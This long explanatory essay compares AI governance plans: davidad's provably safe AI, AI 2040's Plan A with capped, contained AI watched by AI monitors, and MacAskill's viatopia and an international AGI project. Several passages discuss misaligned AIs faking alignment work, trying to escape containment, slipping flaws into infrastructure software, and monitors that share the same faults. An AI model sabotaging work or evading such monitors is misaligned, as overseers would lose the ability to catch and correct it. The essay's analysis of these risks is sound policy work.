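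The last reply is a good one, because in the grid example anybody who thinks kettles can add more than 0.1 knows which number to challenge. The argument about takeover establishes less than the plan needs. A superintelligence might predict the world with an enormous neural network that no person could audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable.

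Their solution for people is the same as the grid model's for kettles. The model requires the policy to be safe whatever people do within certain limits, rather than predicting what they will do. This works for a grid because the battery can cope with any pattern of demand up to 0.1. It is much harder to imagine a plan that would stop people from building dangerous AI no matter what they did.

davidad told Labenz that a model need not forecast events. Nobody can predict the weather 15 years ahead, but it might be possible to prove that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%. He also pointed out that successful scientific theories tend to be simple and to hold up in new situations, and that physicists have tested theirs far beyond the scales that matter for infrastructure. That is persuasive for aircraft, factories and power grids. The original system would also have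 had to deal with governments, markets and armies, for which there are no comparable theories.

Optimisation makes errors in the model more dangerous, because an AI that searches millions of policies for the best one will tend to find any error that makes a bad policy look good. Worst-case mathematics is davidad's defence against this, but it protects only against possibilities that somebody included in the set it considers.

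### Can anyone define harm?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a tentative definition of harm. An event harms someone if it leads to an outcome worse than a chosen default and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose a model rates a patient's possible outcomes from 0 to 1, with a default of 0.6. Drug A leaves her at 0.4, and drug B would have left her at 0.7, so giving her drug A was harmful. If the default were 0.3 because most people with her disease die, the same decision would not be harmful. The definition is precise, but somebody has to choose the default, and most of the moral disagreement is about that choice. Dalrymple and colleagues describe applying the definition in a complex model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

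davidad's reply is that safety doesn't require a complete theory of what people value. You can protect someone's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, even if you understand nothing about music. He hoped to find similar limits for human life as a whole, based on the boundaries that separate people and other living things from their surroundings. Laws do something comparable when they forbid particular acts without defining a good society.

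Engineers already use such limits successfully. For example, they can require a car never to hit a pedestrian even though they can't write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like. The approach becomes less convincing as the system's task grows. A very persuasive chatbot might end the acute risk period without injuring anyone or crossing a physical boundary, but still leave one faction in charge of the world. To exclude that outcome, the stakeholders would have to agree on a formal definition of unfair influence. Kolly and Segerie also point out that nobody has settled who the stakeholders are. They could include countries, religions, companies and people not yet born, and each would need a weight in the bargaining.

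davidad expected that if any of his main hypotheses failed, people would find out before deployment, so the project would be a flop and not a catastrophe. This is plausible for a missing proof, since without one the system never starts. It is less plausible for a bad specification. A policy can satisfy a mistaken specification perfectly, and the proof certificate would then be valid. Only the people and AIs searching for loopholes could catch the mistake.

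### Will the proofs scale?

In 2017, the best methods could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons. Kolly and Segerie report that branch and bound had raised this to a million by 2022. But researchers had verified reinforcement learning agents only in simple environments such as Atari games, and Kolly and Segerie were unsure whether anyone could do much better within a few years. Even for ordinary software, the work needed to prove a program correct has grown rapidly with its size.

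The plan avoids the hardest version of this problem, which is verifying the giant AI itself. In davidad's current version, that AI produces a piece of software or a small neural network with one task, and the verifier checks only the product. Ammann also hopes AI can learn to find certificates like the one for the grid, even for systems where no person could write one. AI has recently become much better at writing proofs, which helps with finding certificates but doesn't make the specifications more accurate.

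The best evidence comes from software, where an American defence programme called HACMS built formally verified components that withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, including on a manned helicopter. ARIA's decision to begin with cybersecurity therefore makes sense, since both the program and its specification are already in a formal language. No comparable result exists for a system that has to act across a whole economy.

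### Who finishes first, and with how much power?

Kolly and Segerie thought the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year while others trained and checked the system. They also noted that the plan needs near-human-level AI to write the world model, so it can start only when very little time is left. A less careful developer, who needs neither a world model nor a proof, could easily finish first.

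Dalrymple and colleagues answer that much of the work has to be done only once. After researchers have good specifications and tools, checking the next system should take little effort, and developers will have less reason to skip it. That may be true eventually, but it doesn't help with the first system. Dalrymple now agrees with the critics about timing. He said in July that the method would have needed to be ready already to prevent someone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence.

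A halt of the kind Scher and colleagues propose could provide the years the architecture still needs, and the existing models left in use might be good enough to help write the world model. The halt would in turn depend on the architecture for something to accomplish. But a government strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt for decades would already have ended the acute risk period for as long as the halt lasted. It would have less need for AI to end it, and might reasonably prefer davidad's masks and power grids to his planetary infrastructure.

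That would also avoid the objection that a system able to end the acute risk period is already too powerful. Kolly and Segerie write that the main policy "can function almost like an AGI". Critics of such designs argue that dividing an AI into limited parts will either make the whole too weak to matter or leave the full alignment problem in one of the parts. davidad accepted that one part would be very capable, but he relied on the specification and the verifier to direct it, and on algorithms in which a clever AI can speed up the search for an answer but can't make a wrong answer pass the check.

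This is a reasonable defence against an AI that tries to cheat, but it offers no protection from the people who write the specification. If the system can stop every other group from building superintelligence, whoever controls the list of permitted actions has more power than any government has ever had, and a proof that the system will obey them makes that power more secure.

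## How would Plan A use capped AI between 2029 and 2040?

davidad stopped relying on international coordination because he doubts that China has enough reason to slow down. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* assumes that it does. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, a year before companies would otherwise have built superintelligence. They spend the 2030s running AIs about as capable as the best human experts, in enormous numbers, and use them to solve alignment and most other problems.

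Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend the policies without expecting governments to adopt them. They do predict that adopting the policies would have the effects they describe, including the economic growth. A critic can therefore say the deal will never happen without contradicting them.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario but isn't a listed author, gives an unofficial account in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He thinks China might agree because it shares America's fears and is currently losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. That is plausible as long as Chinese leaders expect to keep losing. If they expect to make their own advanced chips soon, as davidad believes, a tie would be much less valuable to them.

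### The stages

The dates below come from ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese news report on the plan, and most of the enforcement details come from Alexander. Neither account gives a number for any exit condition after the first.

| Years | Rule | Who enforces it | What AI does | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029–30 | Nobody trains new models, but existing ones keep running | American and Chinese auditors | Ordinary work | Both governments can find nearly all AI chips and inspect their use |
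| 2030–35 | AI may improve up to a ceiling, which both countries raise together | The same two countries, within a consortium of most states | A growing share of all work, about 85% by 2035 | AI reaches the level of top human experts |
| 2035–39 | The ceiling stays at that level | The same | Most of the economy's work, plus alignment research | People can reliably train honest AI and check that they have succeeded |
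| From 2040 | The ceiling rises gradually | The consortium, with AIs checking their successors | Takes final control of weapons, then develops superintelligence | No fixed end |

The plan after 2029 depends on knowing where the chips are. Only a few companies design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so the two governments could require them to supply only licensed customers and post inspectors in the factories. Most existing chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records could be used to trace many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Those chips would move to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could see what the other was doing. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. The MIRI researchers expected robust controls on chips to take two to five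 years, so the first stage might last longer than in the scenario.

Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would then resume training. The ceiling limits what a model can do, so better algorithms don't weaken it the way they weaken a cap on compute. But regulators have to measure a model's abilities well enough to know when it has reached the limit.

Alexander gives two reasons for capping AI at the level of top experts. Such AIs would resemble today's closely enough that today's alignment methods might mostly work on them. If the methods failed, people could still keep the AIs inside their data centres, which wouldn't be possible with a superintelligence. The connections out of each building would be so slow that copying a model's weights through them would take decades, and guards would search visitors for USB drives. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the models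 did and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would also deliberately build some misaligned AIs, under tight control, to test how close these AIs could come to escaping.

The AIs' first research task would be to make themselves trustworthy enough to do alignment work without faking it. Billions of them would then work on the main alignment problem, while people debated which values AI should have and how far it should obey governments.

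The exit in 2040 has two steps. First, once people are "very certain" that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents would still make policy, but if one ordered a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. Alexander wants this because the remaining dangers, such as war or a broken deal, would come from people. The second step, superintelligence, requires stronger evidence, because a method that works on human-level AI may fail on something far more capable. In the scenario, the second step follows almost immediately, but Alexander says that is only to keep the story moving, and he would give the AIs until 2100 if they asked for it.

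### Bought time and open research

The plan's principles are to buy time, publish AI research and spread AI and computing power widely. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, argues that a longer delay isn't automatically better, and that five well-used years could reduce the risk much more than ten badly used ones. Alignment might need hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed, so a decade without capable AI might achieve little. Researchers also have to study the right kind of system. If they had paused before anyone invented the transformer, they might have had to discard most of what they learned.

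A deal would also let developers accept some loss of performance for the sake of safety, which the co-author calls a safety tax. Many models now reason in written words, which people can monitor. A model that reasoned entirely in its internal numbers might be more efficient, but its overseers would have much less to read. Companies in a race would be tempted to switch. Under Plan A, both countries could ban the switch and use extra computing power to make up for the lost performance.

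The delay might not last. Alexander notes that the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives an international slowdown about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. The co-author separately estimates a risk of around 20% that a secret project overtakes AI development under the deal. A competent Chinese project might divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power.

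A reader commenting on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* asked what would happen if a secret project developed a far more efficient, brain-like design. The reply was that such discoveries seem rare among teams with little computing power. Even a discovery as valuable as the transformer, which reduced the computing power needed by an estimated 7.2-fold, would leave a project with 0.5% of the world's computing power at a 28-fold disadvantage relative to the world total. But the project could also use every algorithm that the rest of the world published.

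That is the main cost of open research. The co-author compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches governments and the public |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Selected auditors see the code and publish filtered reports | 24% | 40% |
| Auditors work in near-total isolation | 7% | None |

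The scenario uses the first arrangement, though companies would still keep their models' weights secret. Outside experts could then test one another's systems, and each country's regulators could check that the others were applying the same rules. Companies would have less reason to race, since competitors could copy any improvement, but also less reason to pay for safety research, so the co-author suggests large subsidies for it. The percentages are rough personal estimates, but the choice is real because regulators can't set a detailed limit on capability if nobody outside the companies understands how the models work.

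### Data centres in Mongolia

Plan A gets most of its progress from more computing power, because a secret project can copy an algorithm from a published paper but can't copy a data centre. The drawback is that if the deal collapsed in 2036, each country would have far more chips to race with than it had in 2029. The plan's defenders and critics both call this "dry tinder".

The plan's solution is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres there, so each would install the means to destroy them as it left. American chips would also stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted messages. If the deal collapsed, both countries would fall back on smaller stores of chips, with sizes agreed in advance to reflect the balance of power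 before the deal.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why failure here looks worse the less someone fears the present course. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, extra chips can't make matters much worse. But suppose the risk without a deal is only 10%, because a shortage of computing power would have kept AI from improving itself very fast. A failed Plan A would remove that shortage and could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

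In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that vulnerable data centres would keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side's weapons can survive a first strike. A data centre that can't survive one gives its owner a reason to act first and its rival a reason to seize it, and either might act on a false alarm. The co-author replies that neither side could gain by seizing chips that would destroy themselves. This reply addresses the risk of theft better than the risk of false alarms.

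The plan predicts that AI will be doing about 85% of all work by 2035. Destroying most of the data centres would then be like destroying most of the workforce, and a president might well refuse. This conflicts with the co-author's claim that destruction should do both countries very little harm, since they would return to the balance they had before. The co-author proposes adding to the protected stores some chips that can run only certain safe models, which would help if there were enough of them to keep the economy going.

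### Compared with a halt or a race

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a 95% chance of a great future under a well-executed ten-year Plan A. It estimates 50% under a crude ten-year slowdown, enforced by harsh compute caps with no exceptions for safety research, and 20% under no slowdown, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan D.

The 95% applies only if governments carry out the plan well. Suppose the deal has an even chance of collapsing, and that a collapse leaves everyone where they would have been under Plan D. The chance of a great future is then 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 58%. This is still nearly three times the 20% for no slowdown, and it is a more realistic figure than 95% for a government deciding whether to sign.

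The co-author considers a complete halt, or Plan S, worse than Plan A because the deal might not last. If a halt collapsed after ten years in which nobody had built or studied stronger AI, the race would resume with little progress on alignment. Under Plan A, AIs would have done much of the alignment work by then. This is a serious argument against a halt meant to last generations. But a halt would leave fewer chips for the next race, so its collapse might be less dangerous. Some opponents of Plan A object to giving AI control. One participant in the discussion of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* called doing so in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and wanted campaigners to push for Plan S.

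Nobody has worked out the alternatives to Plan A in as much detail. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2040, wrote the day after its release that competing plans needed their own scenarios, since difficulties can go unnoticed in vague plans. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander prefers a global agreement to anything else but thinks it probably won't happen. Alexander therefore wants people to prepare for a world without one, in which much would depend on how seriously individual companies take alignment.

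### Is a billion experts still a cap?

Plan A limits how capable each AI is, but Alexander describes no limit on how many run at once or how fast they think. Bostrom's 2014 book described a "collective" superintelligence made of many lesser minds.

Alexander expects millions to billions of AIs and imagines them spending tens of billions of researcher-years on alignment. The world's roughly ten million full-time researchers would need a thousand years to do ten billion researcher-years of work, which Plan A's AIs would do in less than a decade. The AIs would far outperform humanity as a whole on any problem that people can divide into parts.

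Some problems can't be divided among many workers. A thousand good mathematicians may never have the idea that one great mathematician would have had, and copies of the same model will tend to miss the same things. Experiments also take time, and adding more scientists doesn't change that. The AIs might therefore be superhuman at software and mathematics while making ordinary progress on the biology of ageing. But a regulator who tested one copy at a time would find each to be an expert below the ceiling, and would learn nothing about what a hundred million of them could do together. Aguirre's plan addresses this more directly by limiting the total speed of any one system.

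Containment keeps Plan A's AIs bounded, but it looks much stronger against some dangers than others. Slow connections and searches at the door make it hard to steal a model, but they do little to control what the model tells people. AIs that do 85% of the world's work must constantly send out designs, instructions and advice. A misaligned AI could therefore do harm without escaping, for example by putting a flaw in the software for a power station.

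People couldn't check that much work, so they would depend on AIs to monitor other AIs. The plan takes these monitors from different companies and countries so that they won't all share the same faults. Open research makes this harder, because if every company trains its models with the same published methods, an American and a Chinese model may go wrong in the same way, and the monitor may not detect the problem.

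The AIs would influence politics too. Alexander partly credits AI forecasters for the good decisions of the 2030s, because voters and politicians would trust them to predict each policy's effects. For much of that decade, though, the same generation of AIs would be kept in locked data centres because nobody is sure it can be trusted. A sympathetic reviewer, in *Plan A by AI 2040*, largely endorses the advice but expects the real future to be harder for people to understand than the scenario's. If so, people would depend on the forecasters even more.

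### Could an economy double every year?

The plan predicts that the economy will grow far faster than it ever has. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* puts the predicted growth at 50% in 2032, and by 2035 the economy doubles every year. Only 8% of Americans are predicted to have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

A citizens' dividend, funded by income from AI and robots, replaces lost wages. In Alexander's account, it starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, whereas ITmedia reports about $1 million. The accounts may differ because the AI Futures Project has kept revising its report, as late as September 23 according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026).

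The dividend rises 64-fold in two years, from $25,000 to $1.6 million, while an economy that doubles annually would grow only fourfold. The dividend rises faster because the government ties it to the production of computing power, and because Alexander adjusts the amounts for an extreme fall in prices. Someone who received $1.6 million could buy a very large amount of whatever AIs and robots make cheaply, but not necessarily a house by the sea, because there would be no more coastline than before.

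Other forecasts are much lower. RAND, an American research institute, compared a world of AI assistants with one in which AI can replace workers completely. Growth averaged 3.8 percentage points a year higher in the second, which RAND treats as an upper bound on the benefit. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three scenarios up to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In *Superintelligence soon* (2026), Pethokoukis thinks the economic argument is weak even for readers who accept the technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

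The prediction could still be right despite these forecasts. No economy has ever gained a billion expert workers in a few years, so past growth is a poor guide. But an economy can double in a year only if people and robots build new factories, mines and power lines about as fast, and the sites for these need approval. Critics cited by the Windfall Trust question how quickly businesses would adopt the technology and how much automated research would achieve. Their doubts seem reasonable, and 50% growth by 2032 looks much less likely than a large but slower boom.

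Slower growth wouldn't stop alignment research and would leave less dry tinder, but it would weaken the plan politically. Kokotajlo says in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and Alexander tells people who want faster AI that Plan A would give them more growth than they had hoped for.

If the growth did arrive, it would bring back a problem that delaying superintelligence was supposed to ease. Forethought had warned that institutions can't keep up with a century of technical progress in a decade, and Plan A's 2030s might contain more than that. Countries could also start racing to grow. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. Alexander says governments would confine the fastest growth to special zones, which every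 party could inspect.

### Who would hold the power?

Plan A would let dozens of companies in several countries have AI of about the same quality, so that the winner of a race would not control the only superintelligences. Anyone with enough chips could use the published research to join them, much as new firms can enter the car industry.

Governments would be far less equal than companies. America and China would set the ceiling together, which would prevent either from dominating alone but leave both dominant over the other members. Those members would receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". He considers even this a gesture, because no other country could do much about AI. Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land rather than as countries with interests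 of their own. Mongolia, which borders China, would host most of America's computing power without a real vote on how anyone used it.

Other critics compared the chip rules to a "global panopticon". Alexander rejects the comparison in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, explaining that the rules exist so that America and China both know where the chips are. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, accepts that the plan has real downsides but doesn't think they make it authoritarian. They have a good case, because inspectors would track industrial hardware, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* opposes any surveillance of researchers, which the MIRI draft would allow. Their case gets weaker as dangerous AI comes to need fewer and more ordinary chips, which is one of Alexander's reasons for wanting to finish within a few decades.

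The plan offers less reassurance to ordinary citizens. According to ITmedia, people who lose their jobs in the race scenario also lose their political and economic influence and come to depend on a few rulers. Most people would lose their jobs under Plan A as well. They would have the vote and the dividend, but a later government could cut the dividend. They also couldn't threaten to strike, and a government that got its income from robots would have little need for their taxes.

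The handover in 2040 would make such changes harder to correct. The scenario's cautious decade is meant to keep everything reversible until then, but after the handover a government that changed its mind would need the AIs' consent to take back control of its weapons. Alexander doesn't specify who must be "very certain" that the AIs are aligned, or what happens if the US is certain and China isn't.

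## What is viatopia, and what does it ask of the interim?

MacAskill, writing for Forethought, uses "viatopia" to mean a society that could make irreversible decisions well. Plan A's handover of weapons to AIs would be one such decision. He doesn't think stopping AI development now would bring viatopia closer.

MacAskill first used the word "viatopia" in August 2025, five months before his essay *Viatopia*. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argued that avoiding catastrophe isn't enough, because humanity could survive and still have a far worse future than it could have had. He suggested that viatopia would plausibly be a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures are still possible, and people make major decisions through careful reflection.

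The newsletter version of the 2026 essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia precisely, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent, well-informed observer would assign.

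Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A society with a 60% chance of an outcome worth 90 and a 40% chance of extinction has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies. A society certain to reach an outcome worth 45 doesn't qualify, even if its people are comfortable. But the first society fails the condition of very low existential risk, so the formal definition can conflict with the list of features. MacAskill has another definition for people who don't think value can be added up like this. It requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, which fits the list much better.

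MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims straight for it. Later generations have usually found their ancestors' utopias repellent. He also contrasts it with what the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism, which has no grand aim and fixes urgent problems one by one. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he described in February 2026 how followers of all three approaches might treat superintelligence. A utopian might program it with a favourite moral theory and let it take over. A protopian might want it as soon as possible because it could cure diseases. Someone aiming for viatopia might accept waiting longer for those cures to avoid lock-in, an arrangement of values or power that becomes practically impossible to change.

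### The four conditions

Existential risk is very low when no accident, war or takeover is likely to ruin humanity's prospects. Achieving this would require ways for rival states to avoid war and regulators who can check dangerous AI. MacAskill proposes that the US government require each leading AI company to write down how its AI should behave and provide strong evidence that the AI complies and has no hidden goal. A single engineered pandemic could make a society fail the condition of very low existential risk. Even if people survived, the pandemic could do lasting damage. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that a catastrophe on that scale might destroy existing democracies and leave people less trusting and cooperative.

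Many moral views can flourish if people can live by different ideals without imposing them on one another. A society would fail this condition if one faction held all the power. MacAskill mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of many communities, each pursuing its own utopia, which anyone may leave. He also told 80,000 Hours that he hopes groups will trade. People who want to preserve the Earth's biosphere could look after this planet while people who want as many happy lives as possible settle other stars, and both might get nearly everything they want. Trade helps less if two groups both want the stars but disagree about what happiness is. A right to leave might not be enough either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how believers might use future neuroscience to make their faith almost impossible to doubt, and do the same to their children, who might then never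 want to leave.

Options stay open as long as nobody makes a choice that later generations can't undo. Constitutions could expire unless people renew them, and treaties could postpone claims on other star systems. AI makes irreversible choices easier. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who may change sides, but an AI army could stay loyal indefinitely. Two democracies could also bind themselves permanently by building AIs to enforce a treaty forever, even if both later regretted it.

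The fourth condition, reflective decision-making, needs voters who understand the choice and leaders who hear good objections. MacAskill suggests choosing some decision-makers by lot and using approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. He doubts that a single ruler would reflect well, because people stop arguing with the powerful. A democracy could also fail by deciding the rights of digital minds too quickly. Forethought expects companies to train AIs not to ask for rights, so voters might never hear the case for those rights.

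### Does viatopia require a pause?

None of these conditions limits how powerful AI may be, so a world that never paused AI research could, in principle, meet them all. A pause also isn't enough to meet them, since a dictator who banned AI research for a century would still fail most of them. MacAskill describes viatopia as a goal for the transition to superintelligence and the society that follows it, and he thinks the intermediate state could be short because superintelligence might speed up the reflection.

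MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he is definitely in favour of slowing or pausing later, when AI reaches human level and begins to automate AI research, which he expects to be the fastest and most dangerous period. By then people would have better AI to help them, governments would be more alert, and alignment researchers could study the last generation of models before the most dangerous ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as the point when AIs do half the work of machine-learning researchers. MacAskill imagines a panel of prominent scientists, including some sceptics, declaring that the trigger has been met. Governments would then hold a convention to decide what happens next.

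He thinks the pauses people now advocate would be counterproductive. If companies stopped new training runs, those behind the frontier would catch up, including some he trusts less. He also shares the "dry tinder" worry that Forethought raised against Plan A, since factories would keep making chips during the pause. He would like algorithms to improve sooner, so that AI starts automating its own development while there are fewer chips to run it on.

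These are good objections to a ban on training alone, but they are weaker against the MIRI draft, whose rules on chips and research would also hold back companies trailing the frontier. MacAskill sees more promise in limiting the number of chips, though idle factories and power stations could restart quickly. He also argues that cheaper safety measures are much more likely than an international pause. If so, campaigners would have reason to put those measures first even if a pause were well designed.

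Forethought's researchers may not all be equally sceptical. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a commenter who appears to be Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill's co-author on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, hesitates to call for a pause now but tentatively thinks a world about to begin an international pause would be better than the actual one.

### What can't wait for superintelligence

If an aligned superintelligence could solve humanity's other problems, people might need to solve only alignment in advance. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, there is little point in people searching for drugs that AI will soon find much faster.

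But some challenges will arrive before superintelligence can help. A group of people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and they may be able to do this before AIs could do it themselves, because human plotters start with money, rank and allies. The plotters would then own any superintelligence that came later.

Other opportunities will close. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, politicians serve fixed terms, and leaders need time to learn enough to judge an AI's advice. Superintelligence might not shorten these delays much.

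Some deals are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, which is true if each extra unit of resources matters less than the one before. If a country values resources by their square root, for example, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth 0.2.

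The argument still holds if one side is ahead, but the acceptable split changes. On the same assumption, a country with an 80% chance of winning would want at least 64% of the resources, since √0.64 is 0.8. Its rival, with a 20% chance, should accept anything above 4%. Many splits would satisfy both, but the winner would gain by breaking the deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very challenging, and hope that AI can help.

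### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's most detailed suggestion for sharing power is a joint project of several governments. He sets it out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress that he doesn't currently plan to continue. He tentatively prefers such a project to the alternatives he considers feasible, but is sure many of his details are wrong.

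This project is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Unlike ControlAI's GUARD, which would stay below superintelligence, the project would eventually build it.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. He would like China to be a member, but assumes the United States would refuse to have it as a founder.

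| Who holds the equity | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

To be in good standing, a country outside the project must not attack members or train models above 10^27 FLOP without permission. In return, it would receive access to some of the project's AI, a share of profits and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would cut countries not in good standing out of all trade in AI.

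Members would need the project's approval to train above the same threshold of 10^27 FLOP, and would have to let inspectors verify that their models weren't gaining the ability to automate AI research. Aguirre proposed the same number, but as a limit for everyone. The project, by contrast, would hire one or more companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants it far enough ahead to stop for months without being overtaken. He accepts that AGI would come sooner as a result and would gladly make that trade, but someone who thinks alignment could take decades would consider it a very bad one.

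Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, including which values the AI may have, when to deploy it and whether to publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of them would have to agree to decrypt the model.

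The draft treaty in the appendix omits the rule about six founders, and the project would be much weaker without that rule. Companies can buy equity but can't vote. If they bought the whole 23% and their shares weren't counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is more than the two-thirds needed to pass a major decision alone. Under either version of the rules, no major decision could pass without the United States. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the American government could veto any penalty against itself.

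The podcast's host, Robert Wiblin, told MacAskill that some readers considered the project dystopian, and asked whether it was a perfect setting for a power grab. MacAskill agreed that there was "a huge tension". He answered that the likely alternative was a project run by the United States alone, and that although any one democracy might become authoritarian during this period, five were unlikely to do so together. Each would also want the AI's constitution to forbid helping with a coup in any of the others.

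That is a strong argument for a coalition, but this coalition would give one member most of the power. An American president who wanted to break the treaty would have half the coalition's computing power on American soil. The kill switches would protect the other founders only if the switches still worked after soldiers had surrounded the buildings, and splitting the weights would help less once the model had been decrypted for use.

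MacAskill thinks the United States might join to share the costs, recruit foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold equipment that American companies need. He concedes that such threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close.

The treaty would be temporary, and members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat also began with a temporary agreement, and the promise of a new one helped persuade other countries to join. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's own argument about deals suggests that five years after AGI is a bad time to renegotiate, because by then everyone will know who has the power.

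### Temporary laws, space and better advice

MacAskill would apply the same principle to other major laws. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the dead shouldn't bind the living. Forethought adds that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation has been done, rather than after a number of years. This might suit a period in which AI brings about decades' worth of change within one parliamentary term. MacAskill thinks temporary rules especially suit AI rights and space, where nobody yet knows enough to decide well.

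The Sun produces about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth, so a country that claimed enough of it could outgrow all others without fighting them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest restrictions that begin only when an intelligence explosion starts, or when the space economy reaches 1% the size of Earth's. They would also require broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system.

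*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that space treaties written now could be worse than the ones superintelligence would help people write later. An expiry date would partly solve this, and having no treaty is also risky because the first country to arrive might keep what it took. Enforcement is a more serious problem. A Forethought researcher in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* agrees that people shouldn't expect binding space treaties to hold, but says the case for working on space doesn't mainly depend on them.

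AI tools for deliberation need much less international agreement. They include fact-checkers, forecasters, policy advisers and AI diplomats that could exchange secrets, find a deal and then delete everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. A similar system might persuade people of falsehoods just as well, so MacAskill suggests an independent agency to rate AIs on whether they improve their users' judgement. He thinks society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much, partly because officials often can't use the best models for sensitive work.

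### Is viatopia too vague to aim for?

On 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked whether the idea was "slightly vacuous", since it seems to say that people should get to a good future by first getting somewhere from which they are likely to reach it. MacAskill replied that viatopia is a framework for organising thought but still rules some things out, giving reasons to reject a benevolent dictator, for example, and to avoid rushing to superintelligence for quick cures. He leaves open how widely to share power, whether AIs should have any, when to make the biggest decisions and how to vote on them. The plans for the interim disagree about these questions too, so viatopia provides a common list of topics but settles few of the disputes.

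The conditions can also conflict. If many groups could build a catastrophic weapon, the surest way to keep risk low might be to leave power with one person or a few. MacAskill says this is "not an insane view", but rejects it because a single ruler would probably have mistaken values and little reason to examine them. This is a convincing account of what would be lost, but it doesn't show that a society with widely distributed power could keep the risk low enough.

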